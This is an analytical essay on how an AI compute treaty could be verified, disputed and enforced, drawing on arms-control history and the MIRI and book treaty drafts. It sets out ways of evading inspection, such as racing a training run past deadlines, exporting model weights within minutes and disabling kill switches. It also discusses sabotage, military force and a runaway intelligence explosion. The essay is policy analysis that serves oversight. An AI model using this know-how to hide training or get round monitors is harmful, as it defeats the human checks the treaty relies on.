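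In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features such as how much inspectors can see and whether inspections start automatically. The team chose the weights for these features, so small differences mean little. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at 54, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 19. The team found that treaties on more dangerous weapons tend to have stronger verification, but that the political conditions of the negotiations explain the exceptions better. The top scores went mainly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, when each had the same reasons to demand thorough checks of the other.

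None of the four top-scoring agreements is still in force. START I expired on schedule in 2009, and the other three ended after a party withdrew or stopped cooperating. Thorough inspections can show each side what the other is doing, but they do not give a government a reason to stay in an agreement.

The longer record is also discouraging. Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that almost 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

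The teams drew different lessons from these treaties. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing their own laboratories and build an international inspectorate slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation, modelled partly on the OPCW, in which unusual readings from monitoring equipment would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Challenge inspections go unused mainly because one state has to accuse another, and an automatic trigger would remove that need. But it would require far more reliable sensors than exist today. If only one alarm in 25 is real, as in the earlier example of 200 monitored sites, most automatic inspections would be of states that had done nothing wrong.

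### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most arms control treaties cover objects that few people need for peaceful purposes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chlorine, which factories use in huge amounts, and treats it as a weapon only if someone means to use it as one. But a chlorine attack leaves gas cylinders, craters and casualties that investigators can examine. A forbidden training run may leave only a file, which its owner can copy and hide.

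Uranium, like AI chips, has civilian uses, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched it. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, so a country with a stock at 60 per cent needs to explain why. Inspectors can't make a similar measurement on chips, because an H100 used to train a banned model is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

Mixed use also makes inspections more sensitive. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places data centres between missile silos, which are easy to see from above and separate from civilian life, and biotechnology plants, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is easy to see, but it may serve businesses, scientists and spies at once. Daley expects a loop between the two governments in which the host restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions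 leave more doubt about compliance, and politicians then demand more intrusive checks. AI could speed up the loop by extracting more secrets from the same monitoring data.

Software also changes much faster than the weapons in these treaties. Chemical weapons inspectors still work largely by rules from 1997. The convention's members first added new substances to its lists in November 2019, 20 months after a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with the nerve agent Novichok, which was quick for a treaty. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth in 20 months. It would fall by a factor of more than 700 in six years, the time between the complaint about Krasnoyarsk and the Soviet admission. If a dispute over a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasted that long, about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to produce an equally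 capable model by the end.

Even the time limits for urgent inspections may be too long. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second could send them abroad in about 11 minutes. A host with 12 hours' notice would have ample time to move or delete a forbidden model, whereas the Soviets could not have hidden their large radar even in a year.

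Finally, private companies hold most of the evidence about AI. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the Soviet government had built the radar, and the US government had its own satellite photographs of it. In a dispute about compute, the logs, code and staff would belong to a laboratory or a cloud company. The host government might not know whether the accusation was true. It would need legal powers to make the company answer, and the company could go to court to protect its secrets.

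Arms control inspectors have worked at private companies' plants before, though under easier conditions than they would face at AI laboratories. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by the company Hercules. But Hercules made missile parts for the American government, which, as its customer, could insist on the inspections. Chemical weapons inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants under national laws that require companies to cooperate. This is the closer precedent, but the inspectors mainly check declared chemicals and equipment, which reveals much less than inspecting a laboratory's research code would.

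The companies also employ most of the people who could interpret the evidence. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years of service. An AI inspectorate with similar pay and rules would have trouble hiring these engineers, and those it did hire might soon return to the companies they had been inspecting.

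## Who would decide a dispute between states over compute

The best judge for a dispute over compute depends on what the two states disagree about.

### What states would argue about

The simplest disputes are about facts, such as whether a site carried out a large training run. Logs, power readings and re-run samples could settle most of them if the host lets somebody collect this evidence. The judge needs technical skill and access to the site, but very little legal knowledge.

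In other disputes, both states accept the facts but classify the work differently. Suppose a treaty bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A developer uses an existing model with 70 billion parameters to generate 500 billion tokens of attempts at programming tasks, which takes 2 × 70 billion × 500 billion, or 7 × 10²² FLOP. It then trains the model on the best 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 billion, or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The developer is well within the limit if only the training counts, but has broken the treaty if generating the attempts counts too, because the total is then 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP.

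This limit comes from the MIRI draft, which allows ten times as much compute, with approval, for a model trained from scratch. A developer might copy half the parameters of an old model into a larger one and spend 5 × 10²³ FLOP training the result. The draft would allow this training, with approval, if the result counts as a new model, but forbid it if it counts as the old one. Research is even harder to classify. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but permits work on applications such as drug discovery. But a better way to train a model of proteins might also work for language models.

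States can also disagree about how to count FLOP. The MIRI draft counts either the operations in the number format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceeds the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. This stops developers from choosing whichever format gives the lowest count, but it doesn't settle other questions, such as whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which raises the work from the usual formula's six or so FLOP per parameter per token to about eight. A run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP by that formula would then take 1.2 × 10²⁴ on the hardware. The draft's phrase "total operations" suggests that the repeated calculations count, but a government whose company had used the formula would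 argue otherwise.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly to prevent arguments over vaguer language. They cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But in the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit, and many seismologists replied that the officials had misjudged how well the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves.

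Finally, states may disagree about changes to the rules. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council confirmed it. If the new limit were 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a company might already have used 6 × 10²³ FLOP on a run that inspectors approved under the old limit. The draft has no rule for work that was legal when it began. A court could decide whether the head of the technical body had followed the procedure, but choosing the threshold is a political decision about how much risk to accept.

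### The dispute clause in the book draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the treaty, published in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits on training as the MIRI draft, but its Executive Council is much larger. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the treaty's members would elect ten more states. Each state on the council would have one vote, with no vetoes. The text comes with a warning that its authors are not well versed in international law and that many of its numbers are guesses.

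A dispute under the book draft would go through these steps:

1. The state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, the Council and the head of the technical secretariat.
2. The accused state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to judge it and to order a challenge inspection.
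4. If a majority of the Council approves the inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours.
5. The Council decides whether there was a violation and what to do about it.

A state with credible information can also ask for an inspection without waiting for an explanation. Inspectors can carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the limit. Before inspectors enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This could catch someone removing chips by lorry, but not someone sending a model out over a network. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspection team, so the agency would keep lists of inspectors whom states had accepted in advance.

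Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council stops it. The book draft provides for similar inspections, but each needs the votes of at least eight of the 15 members of its own Council. The Council also needs ten members present to do business, so six could block a decision by staying away. The draft does not prevent the accused state from voting on its own case or joining a boycott.

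Even so, this Council could rule against any country, including the United States or China. That makes it a more credible judge to other countries, but probably a less acceptable one to those two.

### How the MIRI draft can deadlock

Scher and colleagues kept the 36 hours and the five days, but their Council begins with only the United States and China as members. Both must agree before it can act, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If China accused the United States of hiding a data centre, the American government would have to approve both the inspection and any finding that it had broken the treaty. In a dispute between the two founders, the Council would therefore work like the joint commissions of the Cold War. It could act quickly against any other country, since it would need only two votes.

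Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock blocks a declared training run but not a hidden one. A declared run above 10²² FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. It may use only methods from an approved list, so the inspectors can check the code against the list without guessing the developer's intentions. But if the founders disagree about a suspected secret run, there is no inspection and the work continues. The book draft is more lenient towards declared runs, which may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

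The MIRI draft partly makes up for the lack of a common judge by letting each founder judge for itself. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments, which make their own assessments with help from their intelligence agencies. The draft allows five days for an explanation, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think even that may be too long. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before taking forceful action on their own, but a state has little reason to wait for a ruling that its opponent can block.

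One fix would be to bar the accused state from voting on an inspection of its own territory. With only two Council members, either could then order an inspection of the other, up to the limit of 20 a year. The United States and Russia accepted a similar arrangement under New START, which let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The two Council members would still have to agree on the verdict, but both would have seen the evidence.

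### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents has promised to use it only to serve customers, and a rival government suspects the operator is training a new model there. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips perform 100,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, FLOP a second. The table follows the steps in the book draft and assumes that training begins when the rival complains.

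| Event | Time since the complaint | FLOP performed |
|---|---|---|
| The run passes the ban on large training runs | 7 hours | 10²⁴ |
| Deadline to acknowledge the complaint | 36 hours | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Deadline to explain | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Deadline to let inspectors in, if the Council votes at once | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The accused state could meet every deadline while the run grew to about 20 times the limit, or five times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Six days is optimistic because it assumes that the Council votes as soon as the explanation arrives and that inspectors are ready to enter. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's vote or verdict. If the rival asked for an inspection immediately, the wait could fall to about a day, but the cluster would still perform 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

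A six-day procedure is fast enough for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP only if the cluster has fewer than about 4,900 chips, but for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP the cluster could have up to about 490,000. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs faster decisions as well as better inspections.

Limiting what the cluster can do while the case is open would be more useful than shortening deadlines, which would not solve the problem alone. To answer within seven hours, a government would have to reach the company, find the right engineers and check their account, possibly in the middle of the night. A hurried explanation would also be more likely to contain honest mistakes that later looked like lies.

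### Interim measures

Both drafts include powers that could serve as interim measures. The technical staff can order a pause in a declared training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. If inspectors cannot verify that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. A government that discovers an illegal run on its own territory must halt and report it. But none of these powers is part of the dispute clause, so filing a complaint does not by itself stop the disputed activity. Under the MIRI draft, an accused founder could presumably also veto an order from the technical body.

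Both drafts let inspectors slow the connections between chips instead of shutting down the whole site, so the data centre could keep serving customers. Inspectors could also place copies of the logs and model weights under joint seal and block large transfers out of the building. These steps would preserve the evidence and make it harder for the operator to move the model before a verdict.

Stopping a legitimate business by mistake is expensive, but the owner can be compensated. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, switching off 100,000 chips for six days would cost $36 million, not counting customers' losses. Nobody can reliably undo a forbidden training run, because someone may have copied the model. This difference is a good reason to make interim measures easier to obtain than a final ruling.

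It would also make them easier to abuse. If each of the 20 inspections allowed in a year came with a six-day shutdown, a rival could keep the same data centre closed for 120 days. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, similarly warns that if each country could cripple the other's computing, one might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips. To reduce this risk, a treaty could make interim orders expire after three days unless a judge renewed them, and require states to pay compensation for groundless complaints.

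Before issuing such orders, international courts ask whether the claim is plausible, whether waiting could cause irreparable harm, and whether the matter is urgent. A complaint about a large cluster, supported by suspicious power readings, might well meet these conditions. But the courts are too slow. In 2022 the International Court of Justice took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, which was fast for a court, and Russia ignored the order. In 18 days the cluster could perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times the limit.

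The first order would therefore have to come from inspectors already at the site, with a judge reviewing it within a day or so. That could work at declared data centres, but a hidden one would have no inspectors to give the order, and the host would have to obey a demand to stop work that it denied was happening.

Chips could eventually enforce some rules automatically. Baker and colleagues note that tamper-proof hardware locked to permitted uses would prevent violations as well as detect them. Nobody would need to order a pause, but a fault or a badly written rule could block legitimate work, and the chips' owner would then be the one asking for a quick ruling.

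### The possible judges compared

The table gives rough judgements of five possible judges.

| Judge | Speed | Neutrality | Expertise | Access to secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political council | Hours or months, depending on the votes | Low, since members have allies and interests | Relies on staff | Good for states with strong intelligence agencies, poor for others |
| Technical secretariat | Hours to days | Fairly good on measurements | High on chips and code, lower on law | Sees site data, but governments may withhold intelligence |
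| Standing panel | Days, if members are on call | Good, if both rivals approve the members | Can combine engineers and lawyers | Possible, with vetted members and a secure building |
| Arbitrators chosen for one case | Weeks or months | Good, if the deciding member is neutral | Can match the dispute | Difficult, since vetting takes time |
| AI-assisted review | Minutes to hours | Depends on who built the system | High on logs, uncertain on treaty language | Possible inside a sealed facility |

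A political council should decide how much risk its members accept, because their governments will bear the consequences. It is poorly suited to deciding whether generating attempts counts as training, because members would be tempted to vote for their allies, and a ruling made that way would give little guidance for later cases.

The technical secretariat would know the evidence best, but it would often be judging its own work. If an accused state claimed that inspectors had misread a meter, the inspectors' colleagues would decide whether they had. In both drafts, the secretariat's research division can also interpret the limits on research and propose changes to them, so one office could write a rule, investigate a breach of it and advise on the verdict. The Council could also dismiss the secretariat's head, which would require two-thirds of the Council under the book draft and the agreement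 of both founders under the MIRI draft.

Arbitrators chosen for a single case are better suited to questions that can wait. For example, two states might ask them to settle what counts as further training, and apply the answer to later cases. The arbitrators could not stop a training run that would pass the limit in seven hours, because choosing them could take weeks.

With a standing panel, the states would choose the judges before any dispute arose. The United States and China could approve a list of engineers and lawyers, mostly from other countries, with three on call at any time. Hostile governments have accepted a similar arrangement in the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which has decided thousands of claims since 1981. It has nine members, three chosen by each government and three from other countries. But a compute panel would be asking a government to switch off its own data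 centres, whereas most of the tribunal's cases were about money, and Iran had agreed to a special fund to pay successful American claimants.

AI could help any of these judges by comparing millions of chip-hours of logs with power and network readings much faster than a human team could. But neither government would trust a model that the other had trained, since the developer could have built in a bias. Each government could run its own model on the same sealed evidence, and the human judges could then concentrate on the points where the results differed.

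*Treaty-Following AI* proposes using AI at an earlier stage, through agents that obey their government's instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. If such an agent scheduled the work in a data centre, it might refuse a forbidden training run before anyone needed to complain. The agent would have to interpret the treaty, either by the ordinary rules of international law or by special rules backed by an arbitral body, so the two governments would still need a way to settle what the treaty meant.

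Different kinds of dispute suit different judges. It would be sensible for the secretariat to establish the facts and count the FLOP by a published method, for a standing panel to review interim orders and decide questions of classification, and for the council to set the thresholds. Both drafts instead leave the verdict to the Executive Council, with the secretariat as its adviser. Dividing the work would create some new arguments over which body should hear a dispute, because an accused state might present a question of fact as one of classification to get a slower or friendlier judge. The panel would need the power to settle those arguments at the start, while any interim measure stayed in force.

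### The standard of proof

The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *F* be the harm of acting against an innocent state, *M* the harm of failing to act against a guilty one, and *p* the probability of guilt given the evidence. Acting does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

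Suppose that missing a violation does 20 units of harm on an invented scale. If restricting a data centre's connections for a few days does 1 unit of harm to an innocent state, the restriction is justified when the chance of guilt exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Taking away the state's chips might do 20 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent. Bombing the data centre might do 2,000 units because it could start a war, and would require 99 per cent. In the earlier example of 200 monitored sites, a single alarm had just under a 4 per cent chance of being real, which is slightly too low to justify even the restriction. Two independent alarms raised the chance to about three-quarters, which would justify the restriction or removing the chips, but is far too low to justify an attack.

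Governments that disagree about the danger of AI will also disagree about the standard of proof. Scher and colleagues consider *M* enormous, so in their view even weak evidence can justify action. A government that thinks this fear is exaggerated will want strong proof before it accepts even a brief pause. States would find it easier to agree on a standard for each measure while negotiating the treaty, when nobody knows which state will be accused first.

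Under the drafts, an inspection requires "credible information", and a state needs "credible evidence" before it may use force or sabotage to stop a dangerous project. The second standard is hardly stronger than the first, although force must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Neither draft sets any standard for the Council's finding that a state has broken the treaty.

### Who has to prove what

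The burden of proof sometimes falls on the accused. Baker and colleagues base their verification scheme on accounting for all large-scale compute, so the owner of the chips has to show that their use was permitted. The two treaty drafts also often place the burden on the owner or developer. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed them. The agency can refuse to approve a training run if the developer will not let agency staff see enough of the data. Both drafts also presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

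This approach suits the earlier dispute over 500 chips, in which an engineer said he had forgotten to log a test. The accuser would not have to prove that he was lying, because the host would have broken its duty to keep complete records either way. The judge could order closer monitoring without finding that the test was a secret weapons project. It would be more honest for the judge to return a verdict of "unexplained" than to be forced to choose between innocence and deliberate cheating. The consequences would be mild at first and stronger if it happened again.

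When one state accuses another of hiding a data centre, the accuser should have to provide the evidence, because no government can prove that it has no hidden data centres. Iraq faced a demand for similar proof before the 2003 invasion. It could not fully document that it had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons, and the United States and its allies treated the gaps as signs of hidden stocks, but found none after the invasion. A state that suspects a hidden data centre should at least have to name a place and give a reason for searching it.

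### Secret evidence

The best evidence of a hidden data centre may come from a spy or an intercepted message. If the accuser reveals it, the source may be lost or killed. If the accuser shows it only to the judge, the accused state cannot point out mistakes in it and may suspect that it is false.

The safest use of such evidence is to decide where to inspect. A vetted judge could examine it in private and decide only whether it justified a visit, and the verdict would depend on what the inspectors found. This works less well if the host has time to empty the building or refuses entry, though the treaty could let the judge count a refusal against the host. The Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, provides some precedent. The International Court of Justice held that a state unable to collect direct evidence in another's territory could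 rely more freely on indirect evidence.

British courts sometimes appoint security-cleared lawyers, who see secret evidence on behalf of an accused person but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. Few lawyers could get clearance from both Washington and Beijing, although a panel might train some from other countries. The accuser could also give the panel a hash of its evidence when it made the complaint, to prove later that nobody had altered the file, though this would not show that the evidence was true.

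The accused state may have secrets to protect too. A military cluster used for code-breaking might have suspicious power readings, and the government could clear itself only by revealing what the cluster was for. It could instead switch the chips off, or let in a few trusted experts who would report only whether the work was permitted. A government that refused both options should expect to lose the case, even if it was innocent.

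The two drafts have different rules for sharing evidence. Under the book draft, the agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. If it finds one, it gives every member enough information to check the finding. Under the MIRI draft, both founders see everything, including the training code that developers must submit for approval. This makes it hard for the technical body to mislead either government, but American laboratories would have to show their code to the Chinese government, and Chinese laboratories would have to show theirs to the American government. The remaining members would have to rely largely on what the two founders told them.

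### Whether verification only moves the trust

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that technology could not make a compute treaty "trustless", because states would still have to trust the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right that better equipment cannot remove the need for this trust.

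Moving trust from a rival to a judge can still be worthwhile. A government would have to trust a few people to answer a narrow question and give reasons, rather than trust its rival's account of everything that happens in the rival's data centres. It could also refuse to reappoint the judges if they seemed biased. The MIRI draft reduces the need for trust in another way, by letting each founder check the raw evidence itself. But founders who check independently can reach opposite conclusions, and the draft has nobody to decide between them. Its list of approved training methods would prevent some disputes, although the founders would first have to agree on what to include.

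Friedman would start with narrow promises, limited inspections, concessions that states could reverse, and third-party dispute resolution. This would give a new panel time to earn a reputation. Governments might be more willing to let it stop a cluster of 100,000 chips if it had already handled a dozen small cases about missing logs sensibly. But Scher and colleagues warn that delay will make chips harder to track and monitor. A panel that spent ten years on minor cases might therefore earn governments' trust too late to help.

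His more serious objection is that a ruling cannot give a state a lasting reason to stay in an agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 48 per cent chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Good judges could prevent some accidental failures, such as those caused by a misread meter or an unclear definition. They could do much less about a government that had decided it would be better off without the treaty, and losing a case might give that government an excuse to leave.

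## Enforcing a decision, and what happens when a state leaves

A government that loses a case over compute can obey the ruling, ignore it or leave the agreement. If it ignores the ruling, the other states must choose a penalty. Speed matters as much as severity, because a penalty that only has an effect after a year is little use against a training run that finishes in a month.

### Remedies from mildest to most severe

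The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives its Executive Council four main responses to a violation. The Council can require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military force. It has less power over the harsher measures, because sanctions and force depend on governments being willing to act. The draft does not list a halt to chip sales among these responses, although it presumes that members will refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

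| Remedy | Who could apply it | Time to take effect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Inspectors, on the Council's order | Hours to days at a declared site | Hidden sites; states that lock inspectors out |
| Suspended chip supply | Governments that host the supply chain | Months to years | States that make or have stockpiled chips |
| Surrender of hardware | The accused state, under inspection | Weeks to months | States that refuse; hidden chips |
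| Sanctions | Individual states or the UN Security Council | Months to years | Large economies that can retaliate |
| Sabotage or force | States with the military or cyber capability | Minutes to days, after long preparation | Nuclear powers; hidden or copied models |

Suspending chip supply works slowly. At recent growth rates, a state cut off today would still have 63 per cent of its original share of compute after six months. The threat of suspension also weakens as the state learns to make its own chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that Western control over the chip supply has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, this would leave between 14 and 38 per cent of today's leverage in 2040. But they do not explain how the half-life was measured, and they say the AI model Claude largely wrote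 the section in which it appears.

Joint control of the chip supply would not solve this problem. Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, calls this part easy because all the important firms are in the two countries or in states that depend on them. American auditors in a Shanghai factory could report that its chips were going to an unlicensed buyer, but they could not stop the delivery.

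Surrendering hardware removes the means of further violations, but it requires the offender's help because a large cluster is hard to move. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers, which together weigh about 1,600 tonnes. Governments do sometimes cooperate. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and a month later American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. But in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the deal, and North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons.

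A state could also surrender its known chips and secretly keep the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Roughly 22 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be 330,000. If they could all work together at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days. But the project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage, presumably because it would need far more than one large training run.

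Sanctions can badly hurt a small economy, but they are a weak threat between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the two governments agreed to a truce that autumn. Either could respond to sanctions over a data centre with similar trade restrictions.

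Sabotage is faster once prepared. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. A cyberattack on a training run might corrupt the model or its saved copies, but the developer could start again, probably with better security.

### Protective Actions

Any treaty member could take Protective Actions without waiting for a Council vote. Under the book draft, a state should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it could skip these steps in an emergency. It could then sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips, or bomb a data centre.

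The draft sets limits on such attacks. The attacker must publish which AI activities and equipment it is targeting and the conditions on which it will stop. It must minimise harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the operation to annex territory or change a government. It must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has abated. The Council reviews each attack and can penalise the attacker if the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate.

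Members also promise in advance not to treat a properly limited attack as a provocation and not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise while foreign missiles are hitting its data centres. The Council might not review the attack until after a war had started, and the draft does not stop an attacker with a seat on the Council from voting in the review.

Force can also destroy the evidence that a treaty depends on. For example, inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing. Bombing a data centre would be a worse trade-off if its owner had already copied the model, because the attack would end inspections without eliminating the threat.

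### Whether self-defence covers an attack on a data centre

The draft bases Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter otherwise prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it. The draft argues that self-defence may have to be pre-emptive because superintelligence could threaten everyone very quickly.

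Some international lawyers read Article 51 literally and allow force only once an attack has begun. Many others accept force against an imminent attack, and they often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

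Few lawyers accept the use of force against a danger that is still developing. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor and argued that it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. The United States claimed a broader right to act early in its 2002 security strategy, but a UN panel of senior officials and diplomats rejected that claim in 2004. The panel accepted force against an imminent attack and said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

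Some lawyers would stretch "imminent" to cover a terrible attack that is still some way off, if this is the last chance to prevent it. This is the most promising argument for the draft, since there might be no later chance to stop a superintelligence. But the argument still requires an attack, and a laboratory that trains a dangerous model may intend no harm. The fear is that it will lose control of the model. Lawyers would have to treat a possible accident as an armed attack, which goes well beyond any accepted reading of Article 51.

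Consent offers a better legal basis. A state can allow foreign forces onto its territory, and some treaties give this permission in advance. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but only if its assembly of national leaders decides to. The book draft would let one government decide alone. Permission given in the draft could not bind countries that never joined, and a state that left could argue that its consent had ended. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The legal case for force is therefore weakest against states outside the treaty, which are also the hardest for the treaty to control by other means.

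A Security Council resolution could authorise force against any country, but the United States and China could each veto one aimed at itself.

### How stored-up chips speed a later race

An agreement that limits training but lets data centres grow creates the risk of a sudden surge in training. Owners may spend years lawfully using their chips to answer customers' questions, or leave them idle, but they can switch them to training as soon as the agreement ends. The United States has roughly 16 million H100-equivalents if Epoch AI's estimates are right. A tenth of them, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days.

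Plan A makes the problem larger because it is designed to slow software progress while letting computing capacity grow. Forethought, a research organisation that broadly sympathises with the plan, works through the numbers in its critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Its main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. A *k*-fold increase would therefore speed it up by a factor of 5 raised to the power log₁₀ *k*, or about *k*⁰·⁷.

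| Start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | 14 hours |

These figures come from extending a rough rule far beyond any evidence, and building factories or testing ideas in the physical world would take longer than 14 hours. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to respond.

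Software would accumulate too, because companies would publish methods that governments then judged too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could use all of these at once. Forethought adds that each year more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to try this, so the agreement would have to restrain a growing number of potential cheaters.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone at its normal speed, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, a treaty meant to prevent it could instead cause it by greatly increasing the number of data centres.

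### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A is designed so that the new chips do not remain after the deal ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal collapses, the parties should return roughly to where they were before it. The United States and China would therefore each be able to destroy the data centres that the other built after signing.

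The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each government could destroy its rival's computers without bombing the rival's homeland, which Kokotajlo hopes would avoid a world war. The chips could also have kill switches. In Forethought's account, American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Chip factories and robots would sit in special zones that the other side could also destroy.

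Each country would store a reserve of chips outside its rival's reach. The United States would hold 80 per cent of the reserved chips, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent, the same proportions as before the deal. A country that cheated would lose its newer and much larger computing capacity and have to rely on its reserve.

Whether this deters cheating depends on how likely the punishment is. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats successfully, *L* what it loses if its rival destroys its new compute, and *c* the chance that the rival does so in time. The state can expect to gain from cheating when (1 − *c*)*G* is greater than *cL*, or when *c* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the threat deters cheating only if *c* is above 50 per cent. Suppose the rival has a 90 per cent chance of noticing in time but only a 50 per cent chance of then going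 through with the destruction. In that case *c* is 45 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating when the gain and the loss are equal.

Forethought doubts that the rival would notice in time, or that it would act if it did. A few days' delay could be fatal in the 2030s. A cheater might disable the kill switches, send troops to protect its buildings, or copy its model and research out of the data centres before the rival destroyed them. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres to make the centres harder to defend.

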